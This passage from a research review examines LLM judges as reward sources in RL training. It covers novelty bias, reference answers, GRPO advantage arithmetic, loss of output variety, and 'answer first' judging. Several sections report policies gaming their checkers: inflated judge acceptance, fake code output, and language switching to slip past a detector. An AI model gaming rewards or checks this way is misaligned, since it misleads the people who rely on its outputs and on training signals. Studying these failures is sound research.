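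Removing the encyclopedia excerpt hardly lowered scores on questions that asked for conclusions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores rose by 0.13 to 0.27. The researchers conclude that models can rebuild these canonical arguments from memory. A model judging a philosophy essay may therefore know the encyclopedia's arguments well enough to compare the essay with them, even without a reference answer in its prompt. However, the experiment only tested how models answer questions, so it does not show how they use this knowledge when they grade.

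### Judges that find novelty in narrow questions

Judges behave quite differently when the prompt asks them how novel something is. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, June 2026) introduced RQ-Bench, a set of 1,434 research questions reconstructed from 746 computer science papers. Six models read the earlier work behind each question and proposed five questions of their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4 Pro then scored all the questions from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria, which were originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap in earlier research.

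On average, GPT-5.5's best question scored 2.79 for originality, while the authors' question scored 2.03. This comparison favours the models, since the best of five attempts will usually beat a single attempt of similar quality. But two human experts reached the opposite verdict when they chose between the authors' question and GPT-5.5's best one in 50 cases, without knowing which was which. The table shows which question each evaluator considered less obvious.

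| Evaluator | GPT-5.5's question | Authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts found many of the model's questions narrow, often a small change to an idea in one of the background papers. When prompted to assess this, the judges rated the authors' question as less tied to a single source in 82% and 90% of cases. But they did not count narrowness against a question when scoring its novelty. With Gemini as the judge, a revised prompt that made Gemini's questions broader lowered their average originality score from 2.39 to 1.90.

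Judges therefore seem to give high novelty scores to modest variations on existing work. However, by a measure of semantic similarity, the authors' questions were slightly closer to the background papers than the models' questions were. The authors' questions also came from published and often-cited papers, so a judge may have rated some of them less novel because it had seen them in training.

### Judges that avoid both ends of the scale

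*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) compared models' novelty ratings with those of human reviewers on a five-point scale. Its benchmark, RINoBench, contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted in 2022 and 2023 to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with labels based on the reviewers' novelty scores. Seven models received each idea along with summaries of related work.

In the test set of 277 ideas, none of the models correctly identified any of the 15 that reviewers had considered not novel at all. But five of the seven, including GPT-5 and o3, also failed to identify any of the 34 most novel ideas. They mostly gave scores of 3 or 4. The models' errors averaged between 0.93 and 1.04 points. A judge that gave every idea a 3 would have done better, with an average error of:

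(15 × 2 + 60 × 1 + 87 × 0 + 81 × 1 + 34 × 2) ÷ 277 = 0.86

Judges credit ordinary ideas with some novelty but underrate the most original ones, even when they assess only novelty. One possible reason is that the papers were several years old. An idea that surprised reviewers in 2022 may be familiar to a model trained on later work that built on it.

The models' written explanations were much better than their scores. They mentioned most of the points reviewers had made about what was new and what was already known. As with the authorship labels in the earlier experiments, a judge's explanation may therefore reveal little about why it chose its score.

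### How much the wording of the question matters

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, used newer papers, submitted to ICLR 2026, so that they would not be in the six judges' training data. For the novel ideas, they chose highly rated papers whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. They paired these with less novel ideas, either from poorly rated papers whose originality reviewers had disputed or from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was simply asked for a novel idea in the same field. The judges had to pick the more novel idea in each pair.

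One prompt told the judge that reviewers at a leading AI conference had found one idea novel and the other not. Another prompt didn't mention reviewers and just asked which idea was novel. On pairs with a model-written idea, switching from the first prompt to the second lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points, to below 50%, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. On pairs of human ideas, the switch changed GPT-5.4's accuracy by only about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 21.

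Some of the labels may be wrong, since the researchers assumed that the model-written ideas were less novel. But a computer science professor checked 30 pairs without knowing their sources, including 25 that the best judge had got wrong, and preferred the human idea every time. The instability does not depend on the labels, because if a judge gives different answers about the same pair under two prompts, at least one answer is wrong.

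Another result is consistent with the judges' tendency to favor narrow research questions. When the researchers removed a warning not to credit trivial or incremental contributions, every judge became less accurate on pairs that included a model-written idea. Removing the warning mostly made little difference on pairs of human ideas.

Showing judges related papers sometimes had much the same effect as giving them a reference answer. In one case, a judge had agreed with the reviewers that an idea combining two concepts was novel. After seeing papers that presented each concept separately, it called the idea "a direct combination of existing ingredients", though nobody had shown that the combination itself already existed. Schopf and Färber, citing Boudreau et al. (2016), count a new combination of known elements as novel. A judge that doesn't count such combinations as novel could dismiss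 Gettier's paper after reading about the old definition of knowledge and Russell's story of the stopped clock.

This example is one of ten cases that Sternlicht and colleagues picked because related papers had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In another of the ten, the papers led a judge to call an unoriginal idea novel. Across the study, related papers made some judges more accurate, left others about the same and in some cases made judges less accurate. The example shows one way sources can hurt a novel idea, but not how often they do.

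Citations within an idea can cause a similar error. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes a pilot case in which a judge took a citation as a sign that an idea lacked originality. A judge that reads only the text cannot check the literature, so an idea presented without its sources may look more novel than one presented with them. A philosopher who acknowledged Dharmottara's mirage could score lower than one who presented the same counterexample as new.

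### What human reviewers can tell us

Human experts are a better standard for novelty than current AI judges, but they often disagree with each other. The two experts on RQ-Bench gave the same verdict in only 60% of cases. Schopf and Färber removed about 45% of their initial 6,410 papers, leaving 3,535, because the reviewers' novelty scores differed by more than one point.

Removing disputed cases gives cleaner labels, but it may remove the ideas that matter most for the novelty penalty. Some reviewers might dismiss an unfamiliar idea that others consider brilliant. Schopf and Färber's filter would tend to drop such an idea, and Sternlicht and colleagues would not count it as novel if even one reviewer disputed its originality. Both benchmarks therefore test judges mainly on novelty that human reviewers readily recognised. A judge could pass both and still repeat the reviewers' mistakes on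 disputed ideas.

Researchers can also estimate novelty without asking for opinions. Schopf and Färber mention a 2017 method by Wang and colleagues that treats a paper as more novel if it cites journals that earlier papers rarely cited together. A measure like this would let researchers check whether human reviewers and judges give unusual papers lower marks for soundness. Philosophy papers would need a different measure, because a new argument like Gettier's may cite only standard works.

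### Praise for novelty and low marks for soundness

The results on research ideas are compatible with the novelty penalty because they concern different scores. A judge could give Gettier's argument full marks for originality and still fail it for disagreeing with the reference answer. It could also rate the argument as original but wrongly mark it unsound because of what it has learned about knowledge. The penalty depends only on how the judge scores novel arguments for soundness or overall quality compared with equally good familiar ones.

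Some of the evidence makes this combination plausible. GPT-5.4 changed most of its verdicts when the prompt changed, even though both prompts asked about novelty. Asking about correctness instead of novelty is a larger change and could well produce a larger difference. The RQ-Bench results also suggest that judges praise small departures from existing work, which is consistent with distrusting large ones.

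*Argument Collapse* comes closest to scoring the same texts on different criteria. Its evaluators preferred common arguments even when they assessed creative writing. Creative quality is not the same as originality, but the result is a reason not to assume that judges will reward unusual arguments whenever a criterion seems to favour them.

One test would be to have the same judge score the same sound arguments for novelty and for soundness in separate prompts. If unfamiliar arguments scored higher for novelty but lower for soundness than familiar ones of equal quality, both tendencies would be real. If they scored just as well for soundness, the judge would not be penalizing novelty. Nobody appears to have run this test on philosophical arguments. Research questions cannot be used instead because they are neither sound nor unsound.

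Adding a novelty criterion to the rubric would do little to offset a penalty on novel arguments in GRPO if the judge found similar novelty in every answer. Suppose soundness and novelty each count for half the score, and every answer to a question gets 0.7 for novelty. Each total then includes the same 0.35 points for novelty, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean. Dividing by the standard deviation undoes the halving of the soundness scores, so each answer gets the same advantage it would get from its soundness score alone.

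## What training does with the penalty

GRPO subtracts the group mean from each score, but this does not remove a novelty penalty, so training can turn a small gap in scores into a large change in what the policy writes.

### Eight answers to one question

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a question. The judge gives four sound standard answers scores of 0.8 each, two sound novel answers 0.5 each and two unsound answers 0.3 each. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.21. The last column shows what the advantages would be if the judge had also given the novel answers 0.8.

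| Answers | Score | Advantage | Advantage without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sound, standard | 0.8 | +0.94 | +0.58 |
| Two sound, novel | 0.5 | −0.47 | +0.58 |
| Two unsound | 0.3 | −1.41 | −1.73 |

With the penalty, training makes the novel answers less likely, although they are as good as the standard ones. It also reinforces the standard answers more strongly and discourages the unsound ones less.

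In this group, the novel answers would have kept a positive advantage at any score above 0.63, the average of the other six, so a penalty below about 0.17 would only have slowed their growth. That margin disappears once the policy improves enough to stop writing unsound answers, because the other six then all score 0.8 and any penalty puts the novel answers below average. The size of the penalty no longer matters at that point, because the advantage is divided by the standard deviation. If the novel answers score 0.79, their advantage is −1.73, the same as for the unsound answers in the last column.

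Real judges give equally good answers scores that differ by more than 0.01, so a penalty that small would mostly disappear in the noise. Some variants of GRPO also leave out the division, including Dr. GRPO, which *Checking the Checkers* describes. Without it, a small penalty has a small effect.

### How far the odds can fall

Advantages give the direction of a single step. To find where many steps lead, we need the objective that training maximises, which in many methods is:

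objective = average score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current policy π has moved from it, and β sets how much that movement costs. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the known solution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(score(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when we compare two answers:

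odds of novel against standard = starting odds × exp(−score gap ÷ β)

With a gap of 0.2 and β = 0.1, the odds fall to exp(−2), or about 14% of their starting value. If 10% of sound answers were novel before training, about 1.5% would be novel at the optimum. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues use to illustrate weak regularization, a gap of 0.01 cuts the odds by a factor of about 22,000. GRPO widens the gap further by dividing by the standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 for scores between 0 and 1. These figures describe the optimum, and real training runs stop before they reach it.

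A perfectly fair judge would not make novel answers more common relative to standard ones. If two answers have the same score, the formula does not change their relative odds. Without the KL term, the rarer answer may even become less likely relative to the other. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) modelled GRPO as a competition between kinds of answer. Among equally good kinds in the model, the one that was most likely at the start ended up with all the probability. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives a related proof that correct answers which are already likely have a better chance of gaining probability and gain more of it. Novel arguments are usually rare in the starting policy, so they are at a disadvantage even if the judge does not mark them down. Some designs add a bonus for variety to offset this.

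A larger β protects variety. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that variety declines continuously without the KL term, and that adding the term preserves some variety but lowers accuracy in training.

### Random and systematic errors

Many judging errors do much less harm than a novelty penalty. Suppose a judge passes or fails each answer, and its error rates are the same for every sound answer and for every unsound one. Sound answers then average 1 − FN and unsound ones average FP, where FN and FP are the false-negative and false-positive rates. The difference is:

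J = 1 − FN − FP

With 30% false negatives and 20% false positives, J is 0.5. The signal is half as strong as a perfect judge's, but sound answers still score higher on average. In Rad and colleagues' model, the policy improves when J is above zero, drifts when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative. They found the same boundary when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and added artificial errors to the reward.

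Some models can tolerate a lot of random error in their training rewards. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

A novelty penalty is a systematic error, because it depends on a property of the answer. Suppose a judge passes answers at these invented rates:

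| Kind of answer | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|
| Sound, familiar | 90% |
| Sound, novel | 40% |
| Unsound, familiar | 50% |
| Unsound, unfamiliar | 10% |

The judge fails 60% of the novel sound answers and passes 50% of the familiar unsound ones, so a bad essay with a familiar argument scores higher on average than a good essay with a new one. An overall error rate could easily hide this. If one sound answer in ten is novel and half the unsound answers are familiar, the judge has 15% false negatives and 30% false positives, which gives a J of 0.55 that looks good.

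On most questions, the policy would still learn to write sound answers, because familiar sound answers score best. The reversal does the most damage where the standard position is wrong. Suppose the question is "What is knowledge?" and the policy writes only two kinds of essay, familiar defences of the definition of knowledge as justified true belief and Gettier's argument against it. If the defences pass 50% of the time and Gettier's argument passes 40%, J is −0.1 on this question, and training moves the policy toward the definition Gettier refuted.

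In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on decimal sums to test the effect of systematic errors in the checker. In one run, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to repeat English words in a way that the language detector misclassified. Both models then improved at the sums, so the error had only delayed learning.

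This result is less reassuring for philosophy. The Qwen model lost nothing that mattered by giving up English, because a sum is just as correct in Chinese, but a policy that avoids a novelty penalty gives up the novel arguments themselves. In the experiment, the false-negative rate started near 100% and fell quickly as the policy stopped writing what the checker rejected. Under a novelty penalty, the rate would also fall as the policy stopped making novel arguments, and developers could mistake this for the judge becoming fairer.

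Systematic false positives did more harm. When the checker passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models mostly added the word to correct reasoning, and accuracy stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they wrote code with made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how common the rewarded behaviour was at the start and whether it tended to accompany correct answers. By analogy, a judge that rewards familiar arguments would do limited harm where those arguments are usually sound, and much more where they are not. This analogy extrapolates far from experiments on decimal sums, and *Checking the Checkers* notes that no theory yet covers errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

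### Measured loss of variety

Trained models often give similar answers when asked the same thing repeatedly. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each of 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. They compared the answers' embeddings on a scale where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave answers similar to one another's. When asked for a metaphor about time, they mostly compared it to a river.

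Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the threshold of 0.8 is too low. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20% to 32% exceeded it. Pairs in the original data exceeded it two to three times as often, so the low threshold doesn't explain all the repetition. Nobody collected human answers for comparison, but 80.5% of the 750 metaphors about time in the new sample still used a river.

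*Artificial Hivemind* also had 25 people rate each of a set of answers. Reward models and judges agreed less with the average human rating when the answers were of similar quality. If a judge gives equally good answers different scores, training will favour one of them for no good reason. However, agreement measured by correlation would be lower for these answers even with an unbiased judge, because their human ratings hardly vary.

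These studies examined finished models, so they don't show which part of training reduced the variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, examined the Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They took 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and used embeddings to measure how much the answers varied in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

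| Model line | Fine-tuning on examples | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Variety fell most when models imitated answers written by other models, especially in the Think line, which had only two teachers. Reinforcement learning had little effect, but the Think and Instruct lines used checkable rewards at this stage, so this is weak evidence about judge rewards. DPO reduced variety by 23 points in Instruct, where GPT models judged some of the preference pairs, but by only 4 in Think, perhaps because Think had little variety left to lose. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports that in the earlier OLMo-2 family, variety fell at every stage, including the final reinforcement learning stage.

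Some of this loss is desirable, since a better model gives fewer kinds of wrong answer. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% on a coding test.

The Think line lost 78% of its variety on the task closest to philosophy, which used conversations about contested values. Its answers still contradicted one another, though the researchers couldn't tell whether this reflected different views or just inconsistency. The Instruct line became more uniform in both its positions and its wording.

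### Removed or only rarer

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning removes ideas from a model or only makes them rarer. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and code, and uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reported that the trained models' reasoning paths were all already present in their base models. Training made a correct answer more likely on a single attempt, but with many attempts the base models solved some problems that the trained models did not.

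Failing to find a solution in many attempts doesn't prove that the model can no longer produce it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same optimum as GX-Chen and colleagues to show that a KL penalty prevents collapse. Because exp(score ÷ β) is never zero, every answer that was possible at the start stays possible. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude from the same formula that such training is designed to collapse. The two papers differ over whether an answer with a tiny probability counts as kept.

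A user may hardly notice if training makes a rare argument rarer, but the difference is large over many attempts. If an argument appears in 1% of answers, 200 attempts have an 87% chance of producing it at least once. If training cuts its frequency to 0.01%, the chance falls to 2%. Further training can't easily reverse this, because reinforcement learning only strengthens answers that the policy samples.

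Some results suggest that training can take a model beyond what the base model already does. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard training stalls on the hardest problems because no attempt succeeds, and that an ordered curriculum can get past this limit. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that whether this happens depends on the base model. Models that had mastered every separate skill could still fail to improve if they never sampled a complete solution. After a modest amount of training on examples that combined the skills, reinforcement learning produced large gains.

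Other results suggest that models can actually lose abilities during training. In GRPO, a question affects the policy only when its answers get different scores, so the mix of questions that drive learning keeps changing even when the dataset does not. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that this drift can overwrite abilities the policy had acquired.

Pass@k also misses the loss that matters most here, because a model that drops an unusual solution but keeps a standard one still solves the problem. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics with GRPO and with a method that imitates the model's own shortest correct answers. The wording of correct solutions was 15% less varied after GRPO, and pass@k did not reveal the difference.

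Variety can fall in these mathematics experiments even though checking the final answer does not penalise unusual methods. A judge with a novelty penalty would directly discourage them, and nobody appears to have measured how much further variety would fall.

If training mostly makes ideas rarer, users can recover some of them. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the variety of answers. The blog essay *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* also leans toward the view that training suppresses ideas more than it deletes them, but notes that some habits return no matter how often users prompt against them. It proposes comparing the philosophical work of copies of a model from different stages of training. Its author knows of no such test.

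### The pull toward the judge's beliefs

The same essay warns that training against an AI judge of philosophy "pulls the model toward whatever the judge already believes", which also narrows the model. For example, under the formula for the optimum, if β is 0.1 and the judge gives an extra 0.1 to essays that agree with it, the model's odds of writing an agreeing essay rather than an equally good dissenting one rise by a factor of 2.7. A judge with the typicality bias found in human ratings would also favour the usual wording.

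The essay offers no experiment on this point, but a study of fiction found a similar effect. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write stories. For each prompt, a Gemini model compared the trained model's story with a human one, and the trained model earned a reward if Gemini preferred its story. After training, more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. About 30% were overwritten, a fault almost absent from the stories of the other models tested. Of all the methods compared, this one produced the least varied and least human-like stories. A stronger KL penalty helped only partly and limited the gain in quality.

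The judge had a human story to compare against every time, yet the policy moved away from human stories and toward what won this judge's comparisons. Tone is a matter of taste, however, and a philosophy judge might reward a good argument for a conclusion that differs from its own. The more often it does, the weaker the pull toward its own view. A reference answer could also change the direction of the pull. GPT-5 mostly followed false references when its prompt required agreement with them, so a policy trained with such a judge would move toward the reference rather than the judge's own view.

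### Whether references cause the loss

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of a reference answer on variety. The closest is by Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*. Their reward counts keywords from up to three references, in order, and checks features of style such as length. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which is higher when a model's answers share more wording. Self-BLEU was 23.7 before training, 24.0 after training with the reference-based reward and 23.9 after training with an ordinary reward model.

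So this reference-based reward made wording hardly more uniform, but variety of wording is a poor measure of how varied the ideas are. In the Olmo 3 models, variety of wording held steady or rose while variety of meaning fell. The reward also uses keywords that make up only about 15% of each reference, so it leaves the model more freedom than a judge that compares whole answers.

References can even help preserve variety if they define a whole collection instead of the right answer to each question. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained a judge alongside the policy to tell real scientific abstracts from generated ones. The policy learned to write about the same field as the real abstracts and kept its variety of meaning, whereas training against a fixed judge reduced it. A judge trained alongside the policy can easily spot a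 generated abstract that repeats the others. The use of references was not the only difference between the two setups, though, because only one judge kept learning.

Damani and colleagues always gave their story judge a human story as a reference, so their study can't separate the effect of the reference from the effect of the judge. Shi and colleagues trained the same models with and without a reference, but their benchmark scores measure quality, not variety. A direct test of how the reference affects variety would be to sample many essays from both versions of such a model and have experts count the distinct sound arguments in each set.

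## What goes wrong when the reference is removed

The simplest way to stop a reference answer from lowering the scores of novel arguments is to leave it out of the judge's prompt. But a judge without a reference tends to accept more bad answers, and a policy can learn to write the bad answers that the judge accepts. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, finance and factual questions, where researchers can establish which answers are wrong.

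### Questions the judge cannot answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI judges can grade answers to questions they cannot answer themselves. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the MT-Bench benchmark (Zheng and colleagues). Six models answered all 200 questions, and human annotators marked each answer three times. The team dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

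Five of the models then served as judges. In one task, the judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair with one correct and one wrong. The table shows Cohen's kappa between the judges' verdicts and the human verdicts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

| Judge | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Reference it wrote itself | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
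| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Without a reference, the judges did fairly well on questions they could answer and badly on the rest. A human reference closed most of the gap. The annotators who marked the finance answers saw the same reference, which may have raised the agreement a little.

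A reference has to be correct to help. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' agreement with the annotators was 0.69 with a human reference, 0.61 with a GPT-4o reference that people had verified, and 0.46 with no reference. With a reference edited to reach a wrong answer, it fell to 0.21. Krumdick and colleagues also found mistakes or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40 GPT-4 references that came with the MT-Bench questions. They recommend that developers at least verify their references. Philosophers cannot verify a reference answer in the same way, and in 1962 many would have approved "Knowledge is justified true belief".

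### One right answer or many

References help less when a task has many good answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge sentences from news summaries and answers to factual questions, and varied what else the judge saw. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on good items and on bad ones. Guessing would score 0.5.

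| What the judge also saw | Factual answers | Summary sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| Reference | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Source text | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| Source text and reference | 0.903 | 0.618 |

When the judge checked summaries, a correct reference summary was useless by itself, and adding it to the article made the judgments worse. The judge wrongly rejected 31% of faithful sentences with only the article and 70% with both. Kumar and colleagues think the judge takes a faithful sentence to be unsupported when the reference summary leaves it out.

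Philosophy, like summarising, allows many different acceptable answers, so the summarising result is some evidence for leaving the reference out, though it comes from only one judge and one set of summaries. But the judge was close to guessing both with and without the reference. It needed the article to judge the summaries, and an essay on knowledge has no article to check it against.

### Generous grades

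Judges without a reference usually grade too generously. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they gave incorrect answers too much credit. Adding the reference changed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and human annotations generally supported the changes. Judges also graded olympiad proofs too generously without context, and Claude Opus 4 overrated the failed critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument.

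Generous scores also carry less information. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) examined 12 judges on 5,000 prompts and found that their scores varied from run to run and clustered near the top of the scale, which gives GRPO a weaker training signal.

Lenient judges can still reject correct work because it is unusual. *SLMJury* (2026) studied small models as judges and found that 60% to 65% of the three best judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers. But the correct answers they rejected included competition mathematics with uncommon notation or non-standard derivations.

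### Plausible errors in training

Leniency becomes more serious in training, because the policy produces more of whatever mistakes the judge accepts. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) gives an example from a run with a weak judge. The problem asks for the population of Sun City, which has 1,000 more than twice as many people as Roseville City. Roseville City has 500 fewer than three times as many people as Willowdale City, which has 2,000. The correct answer is 12,000. The judge accepted a short, tidy solution in which the policy calculated 3 × 2,000 − 500 as 550, did not double the result, and ended with 1,550.

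In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters write four answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without a reference. Zhou then trained the model on these verdicts with DPO. Zhou ran two rounds of this self-play and restricted the model's reasoning so that it solved only about a fifth of the problems. A program compared the final answers with the correct ones, but Zhou did not use its results in training.

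The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. As a control, Zhou rewarded correct final answers instead of the judge's approval. The acceptance rate then tracked accuracy, which rose by 3 points, so training on the judge's verdicts had caused the inflated acceptance rate.

Independent judges accepted more of the wrong answers too. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 48% of them before the self-play and 57% after, and Gemma 3 12B went from 76% to 92%. Even when three judges from different model families had to agree, they accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average, up from 44%.

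The size of the gap depends on how often the policy is wrong:

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × FP − accuracy × FN

FP and FN are the false-positive and false-negative rates. The gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy. That limit was about 0.80 here, and the gap reached 0.74. When Zhou let the model reason at length, it solved 84% of the problems before self-play, and the gap after self-play was only 0.09. For essays, the counterpart of accuracy is the share that are sound. That share may well be low on hard philosophical questions, which would leave a policy plenty of room to write unsound essays that the judge accepts.

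Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found similar problems with general requests that have no checkable answer. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality, trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, and then used those judges to train policies. When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, most policies eventually earned the top reward, but their scores from the large model rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by the large model prevented it.

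Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem, because the large model's scores kept rising too. But when the researchers read the answers of one policy trained with such a judge, they found that the answers only looked good. The same policy won about 90% of its comparisons on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark that used a different judge, which was close to the score of OpenAI's o3. So even when a stronger judge agrees, the answers may not be good. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether reference answers would have helped.

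### Making the judge answer first

Zhou also found a remedy that worked on the school mathematics problems. Telling the judge to solve each problem itself, with the policy's answer already in view, left its false-positive rate at 0.719. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing the two, and to accept the policy's answer only if they matched. This cut the rate to 0.012, even with the policy's answer still in the prompt.

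A judge that solved the problems without seeing the policy's answers did equally well and accepted 97% of the correct answers. When Zhou used this version as the training reward, the policy didn't get better at mathematics, but its wrong answers no longer earned rewards. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs.

The matching rule works because an independent judge can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself:

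false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

The judge solved 93% of the problems, so its false-positive rate could be at most 0.07 if it was working independently. The actual rate was 0.719, which shows that it was not working independently. GPT-4 had the same difficulty in an early experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

By the same formula, answering first should fail as a remedy when the judge is bad at the task. Zhou tested this on programming problems by having judges choose among 16 candidate programs. Answering first reduced the gap between the judge's approval and the programs' real success from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. The gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

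Gozel (2026) found in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* that a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8, can also fail in this way. The study used four small Python tasks, with two runs of 96 candidate programs for each. A search repeatedly kept the programs that scored best on a combination of visible tests and the judge's opinion. Gozel then counted the programs that scored well but failed hidden tests.

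| Task | Ordinary judging, two runs | Judge answers first, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 |

On the durations task, the judge's own program accepted badly formed input. In one run, the search ended with programs that passed 0.667 of the hidden tests, exactly the same share as the judge's program. Opus also solved the intervals task in only one of three attempts, so the perfect result there may be partly due to luck. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it in all three of its attempts. Gozel concludes that developers should test whether a judge can do a task before relying on this remedy, and such a test costs only pennies.

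The benefit also varies with the kind of question. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text, and found that answering the question first increased their rejection of wrong answers by only 13%.

### The judge's own answer as the reference

In arithmetic, every correct answer to a problem is the same number. A correct answer fails the matching rule only if the judge's own answer is wrong, so a good judge makes few errors of either kind. A philosophical question can have several sound answers, but the judge has to commit to one. Suppose a judge writes only sound essays, and 90% of them take the standard position. The matching rule would still reject at least 90% of sound essays that take a different position.

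A judge trained only on books from before 1963 would probably reject Gettier's argument. A present-day judge would probably commit to Gettier's conclusion and reject McGinn's defence of the old analysis of knowledge, however good his reasons were. Gozel excludes subjective tasks because committing to an answer on them "has no clear meaning". Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work.

A less strict rule would let the judge write its own essay first and then grade the other essay on its merits. But the judge's essay would then serve as a reference answer that nobody has checked. When GPT-4o had answered a question wrongly, using its own answer as the reference lowered its agreement with the annotators from 0.30 to 0.16, though the margins of error overlap. In Shi and colleagues' comparison of prompts, references that the 11 judges wrote themselves raised their average accuracy by only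 one point.

Even without a reference, seeing the question may anchor a judge somewhat. Kumar and colleagues found that their judge wrongly rejected 20% of correct factual answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. They suggest that the question brought out the judge's own belief, which then acted as an internal reference. The prompts also differed in wording, so the cause is uncertain, but the explanation fits Lee and colleagues' finding that judges fall back on what they have learned.

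Answering first may still help with parts of an essay, because whether a conclusion follows from its premises usually has one right answer. In Aunt Dahlia's argument, the judge could decide which premise contains the moral claim before reading the critique. This might have prevented Opus 4's mistake without committing the judge to a view on whether the is–ought gap exists.

### The cost of each kind of error

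Whether to keep the reference depends on how often each kind of error occurs and how much it matters. For each answer graded, the expected cost is:

cost = N × FNₙ × R + U × FP × A

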